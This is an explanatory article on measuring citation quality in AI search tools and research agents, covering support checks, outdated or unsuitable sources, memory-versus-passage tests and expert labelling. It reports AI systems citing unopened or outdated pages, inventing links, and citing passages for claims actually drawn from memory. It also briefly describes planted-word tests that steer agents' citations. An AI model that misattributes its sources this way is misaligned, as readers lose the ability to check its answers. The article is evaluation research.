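A wrong answer can pass a citation check if its source is out of date. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026. The model searched PayPal's website once, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on the site. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The citation would still pass a support check, since the article supports the answer,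 and it would probably score well on source quality, since PayPal published the article.

The researchers tested 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as footballers' clubs and the wording of drug labels. With its normal web search, Luna answered from search-result snippets alone 53.6% of the time. In a controlled version of the test, Luna and several open models received the same ten search results for each fact, always including a page with the current information. When the model opened no page, 6.4% of answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Differences between the models may explain part of that gap, since the weakest model also opened the fewest pages.

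Cases like PayPal's seem to be the minority. Of the 33 outdated answers that cited a source, 27 were contradicted by the cited page, so a support check would have caught them. The check could catch a smaller share on the open web, where a search may return only old pages.

Citation checks have a similar problem with research questions. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepFact* that these checks wrongly equate support from a cited text with support from scientific consensus. The cited paper may be outdated or disputed, or the agent may have picked it because it agreed with the claim.

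A high support score does not show that a system avoids weak sources. Of the 761,495 citations from ten AI search models covered in *Verified Misguidance*, 27% led to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8% of its citations but misrepresented the source in 42%. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources for 30% and misrepresented the source in 12%, so it would rank far ahead of GPT-5 on citation accuracy. Across all ten models, the published shares imply that about 24% of citations to unsuitable sources failed the support check, compared with 33% of citations to suitable ones.

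### True but badly cited

Many statements that fail a support check may still be true. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* has the most detailed breakdown of such failures for a single product. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, its researchers sent Google 55,393 trending searches, and 7,583 of them returned an Overview. A language model split the Overviews into single claims and compared each with the full text of all the pages the Overview cited.

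| Verdict | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. |
| Missing from every cited page | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages describe a flight around it without entering orbit) |
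| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |

The last three rows add up to 11% of claims. The Coachella claim may well be true, but a reader can't confirm it from the links. Weather forecasts are a clearer example of claims that may be true even though the cited pages don't support them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, largely because Google took its forecasts from live data and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

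The 11% could also be too high because the researchers didn't read cited pages on social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the total. The unsupported share would fall to 5.3% under the very generous assumption that those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the Overviews that cited them.

Other choices in the method make the figure too low. A claim passed if any page cited anywhere in the Overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. This may help explain why the study found only about 5% of health claims unsupported in 74 Overviews, while Agnoli and colleagues estimated that 43% of cited statements in health Overviews were unsupported. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 judge verdicts they checked, but only 20 of those verdicts came from the "clearly supported" class, which contains most of the claims.

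The unsupported claims were also concentrated in certain Overviews. Every claim was supported in 42% of Overviews, while fewer than half were supported in 3%. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, about 22% of Overviews with 13 claims, the average number, would be fully supported. Differences in length explain some of the gap between 22% and 42%, but the average score is a poor guide to any single answer.

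A link can also lead to the wrong copy of the right article. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

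In the Tow Center's test, the tools often guessed when they couldn't identify an article, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Some invented links or cited copies of the article on other websites, and a publisher's licensing deal with an AI company didn't guarantee a correct citation. An invented link fails a support check, but a link to a copy passes because the text is the same, even though the original publisher gets neither the credit nor the visit. The Tow Center could detect links to copies because it knew the right answer to every query. But few people use AI search to identify excerpts, and the tools date from early 2025, so the test is a poor guide to how often ordinary answers now contain a wrong link.

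### Tracing errors inside an agent

A citation can fail because the system invented the statement, or only because it failed to record the source correctly. To separate these cases, Hirsch and colleagues trace each faulty sentence in a final report back through the agents that contributed to it. A judge model searches the material that the last agent received for passages that support the sentence. If those passages already contain the fault, the judge repeats the test on the agent that wrote them.

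In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the lead agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were inventions and the rest were citation mistakes, so roughly 58% of all the errors in AI-Q's reports were statements for which the orchestrator had some basis but gave no adequate citation. These statements may still be false, because some of the material reached the orchestrator without a source.

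The orchestrator made mistakes in 31% of the sentences sampled from its own work, compared with 71% for the agents that wrote research notes. But the orchestrator writes the final report, and much of what the other agents write never reaches it. A developer who looked only at error rates might therefore start with the wrong agent. The tracing is also inexact, since the automated method found the same supporting passages as human annotators for 75% of the sentences they checked.

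### Supported but not used

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page causally influenced what the system wrote. One way to test for influence is to change the fact on the page and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether six open models relied on the retrieved passages or on memory. They found a date or number that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false value, and asked the question again. A model that relied on the passages would give the false value, and one that relied on memory would repeat the original.

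The share of claims that came from the model's memory rather than the passages ranged from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Among the Qwen models, it generally rose with size, reaching 13.3% in the largest. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell from a citation whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

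These rates depend on how implausible the false value is. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, a mid-sized Qwen model answered from memory instead of the passage in 4.6% of cases. The rate rose to 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model rejects absurd evidence, which readers might welcome. About a quarter of the largest Qwen model's answers contained the date in the passage, the date from the model's memory, and a note that the source seemed to be wrong.

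Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checks did no better than chance at identifying claims the model made from memory. They argue that support checks can't do this, because a model answering from memory will cite a passage that agrees with it. That is a good argument about ordinary use. The page and the model's memory usually agree there, and when they do, even a perfect support check has nothing to detect. But their experiment doesn't demonstrate this. After the edits, no passage contained the remembered value, so a careful check should have rejected all of these citations, but the language-inference models they used missed the contradiction.

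Training a system to give correct answers doesn't seem to protect its citations from planted words. Khan and Bhuyan repeated their planted-words test on three search agents trained from the same base model with rewards for correct final answers. On the Wikipedia-based questions, planted words drew the citation for 7.5% to 18.6% of the agents' claims, compared with 9.1% to 14.8% for the base model. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely.

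Khan and Bhuyan's work also casts doubt on one of the high rates that Wallat and colleagues reported, the 55% they found when they planted words in a document that the answer already cited for something else. Khan and Bhuyan got 79% to 90% in a similar test, but they had chosen passages that the answers already cited, and the answers still cited those passages every time after they removed the planted words. A raw rate of this kind can therefore be high even if the planted words have no effect.

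A system can score well on recall without having used any of its cited sources to write the answer. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) compares models that cite while writing with methods that add citations to finished text. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, citing while writing covered 27% of the claims, and 94% of the citations were correct. Adding citations afterwards covered 74% of the claims, and 75% of the citations were correct. Someone who wants to check as many claims as possible may prefer citations added afterwards, even though they can't show where a sentence came from. But a system looking for a page to support a finished sentence is unlikely to look for pages that contradict it.

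*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models should cite their own memory openly. Its model backs each part of an answer with either an excerpt from a retrieved document or a statement of what it remembers, along with a confidence score. The paper then tests whether the scores are realistic, such that statements given 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. This approach would warn readers which parts have no outside source, but it wouldn't prove that the excerpts shaped the rest of the answer.

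### Supported in parts but misleading as a whole

Suppose a report on the battery factory contains these statements:

> The factory will employ 1,200 people. The district has 12,000 unemployed residents. The factory will therefore cut local unemployment by a tenth.

A press release supports the number of jobs, and the employment office's page supports the number of unemployed residents. The conclusion follows only if the company hires nobody from outside the district and nobody who already has a job. If the report cites both pages for the conclusion, a judge may accept it as simple arithmetic, which the AIS standard allows. If the report cites nothing for it, the conclusion has no effect on citation accuracy or the effective citation count.

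Errors like this occur in real reports. Huang and colleagues studied the mistakes that research agents make in order to design test items. These mistakes include citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, merging separate facts into a misleading claim, and extending a finding to cases it doesn't cover. A judge that compares one statement with one page can miss a false connection between two pages.

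Omissions are even harder to detect. If a court had halted construction of the factory and the report left this out, every citation score would stay the same, because the scores are all based on statements in the report. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) uses a list of relevant evidence to measure what a small research agent running on a personal device omits. Showing the agent more of each source raised the share of cited claims that were supported from 45% to 58%, but the agent still cited only about 40% of the relevant evidence.

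A one-sided answer can also pass a support check. When the AI Overview gave 2024 as the year of *Good Grief*, one cited page gave the same year and another gave 2023. That mistake is harmless, but an answer could treat a dispute over a drug's safety in the same way and cite only the pages on one side. The disagreement could be detected in the Overviews study because its judge compared each claim with all the cited pages. A judge given only one statement-source pair at a time would accept the claim, and neither method can find opposing pages that the answer never cited. The DeepTRACE audit therefore scores one-sidedness separately.

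### Statements without citations

None of the three scores measures whether uncited statements are true. These statements may often be true, since in *ReportBench* they were correct more often than cited statements matched their sources. This may be because systems don't cite common knowledge.

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks both cited and uncited statements. An AI agent picks out the checkable statements in a report, such as those containing a number, date or event, then does its own web search and labels each one right, wrong or unknown. The study covered 900 reports from nine commercial products. Manus, a general-purpose agent, had the highest share of statements labelled right, at 82.3%. The other 17.7% includes statements labelled unknown as well as those labelled wrong. Despite having the highest share of right statements, Manus scored second-lowest for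 report quality, at 5.95 out of 10.

A new search can show that a statement is false even when the cited page supports it. But the search can also return the same false page, as it might for the hot-dog-eating championship that Thomas Germain invented.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for an uncited sentence's source elsewhere in the report. A language model identifies the earlier sentences that the uncited one depends on, and the judge checks the uncited sentence against the citations in those earlier sentences. If the closing summary of the factory report says again that farmers oppose the project but gives no link, that claim inherits the earlier passage's link to the farmers' union. This is fairer to reports that cite a fact once and then refer back to it.

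The method uses only the report's own sources, so it still tests support rather than truth. It also doesn't verify claims for which it finds no source in the report, although readers have the most reason to doubt those claims. Han and colleagues separately measure how much of the report has evidence.

### Specialists as the standard of truth

Evaluators who want to measure truth directly usually ask experts which statements are true. Huang and colleagues tested how well this works for research reports. They recruited PhD-level specialists with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed publication in their field. Each specialist proposed six research questions, received AI-written reports on them, and checked claims from the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden test items with known answers. Working without help, the specialists judged 60.8% of those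 items correctly.

This figure needs some care, because 120 of the 143 test items were genuine sentences that the researchers had altered to contain an error. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists got 87 items right, so they missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, depending on how they did on the other 23 items. This is good evidence that experts overlook deliberate errors in plausible sentences, but it doesn't measure their accuracy on ordinary claims.

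The specialists did much better when they reviewed evidence from AI checkers. Whenever a checker disagreed with the existing label, it gave its reasons, and the specialist decided whether to change the label. In the first round, specialists changed a wrong verdict to a right one on 22.4% of the items after seeing the checker's correct verdict, and changed from right to wrong on 2.8%. After three rounds with increasingly capable checkers, their accuracy reached 90.9%.

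Evaluators often validate an automatic checker by comparing it with human labels. On these test items, a perfect checker would have agreed with only 60.8% of the specialists' original labels, so it would have looked mediocre. Low agreement between a model and an expert therefore doesn't show which is wrong.

The result matters less for citation scores than for direct tests of truth, because judging support is a much narrower task. A judge compares a statement with the cited page, whereas these specialists had to search the literature and weigh conflicting papers. Human labels of support still contain errors, as the re-judging at TREC showed.

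### The case for citation scores

A support check needs only the answer and its sources, so evaluators can use it on questions that nobody has answered yet, including a company's own. It also costs much less than checking whether the claims are true. The most accurate truth checker that Huang and colleagues built on GPT-4.1 is right 83.4% of the time, but it processes about 517,000 tokens and costs $1.16 per claim, or $116 for a report with 100 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten cuts the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowers accuracy to 76.3%. Han and colleagues say their whole evaluation, which covers report quality as well as checks against the cited sources, costs $0.50 to $1 per report.

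Citation scores also measure the links that readers can use to check an answer. A person who opened the PayPal link might have noticed the article's date and looked for a newer one. If the model had given the same answer without a link, that person would have had to find a source first.

A low score is a stronger warning when the cited pages contradict the answer than when they lack evidence for it. An answer that its own source contradicts is probably wrong. When Walters and colleagues tested facts that had changed, 82% of the citations for outdated answers contradicted them, compared with under 1% of the citations for current answers. Missing evidence, the more common failure in Google's Overviews, is a much weaker sign of error, since support and accuracy were unrelated in the health Overviews that Agnoli and colleagues studied. Readers can better judge how far to trust an answer when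 evaluators report the two kinds of failure separately.

### Reading accuracy, recall and the count together

"High" and "low" in this table are relative to other systems on the same test. The table assumes that the evaluator judged recall by reading together all the pages cited for a statement.

| Accuracy | Recall | Effective citations | What a reader or buyer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Most statements have evidence behind their links. Copies of one source or easy facts may still inflate the count. |
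| High | High | Low | The answer is probably short and well sourced, which suits a narrow question. |
| High | Low | High | The links are reliable, but many statements in a long report lack evidence. Readers should treat those as unchecked. |
| High | Low | Low | The answer has a few good links, perhaps for its easiest statements. They are no guide to the rest. |
| Low | High | High | The evidence is mostly there, but readers have to find it among many useless links. |
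| Low | High | Low | A short answer has evidence for most of its statements, along with surplus links that don't help. |
| Low | Low | High | A long report contains many good links, many bad ones and many statements without evidence. The count alone would make it look strong. |
| Low | Low | Low | Readers can verify little of the answer. It may be true, but they need another source before relying on it. |

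A buyer who sees only an accuracy figure can't tell the first four rows apart. Even a high figure leaves a good chance of error when a decision depends on several statements. If 90% of citations support their statements and errors are independent, the chance that ten cited statements are all supported is only 35%. That chance is higher if errors cluster, as they did in the AI Overviews, but then the answers that contain errors tend to contain several.

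Before choosing a system, a buyer could test it on some of their own past questions and have someone who knows the subject open a sample of the links. The reviewer can check whether each page contradicts the statement or merely lacks evidence for it, whether the page is current, and whether several links trace back to one original source. They can also list important facts the system left out, which none of the three scores measures.
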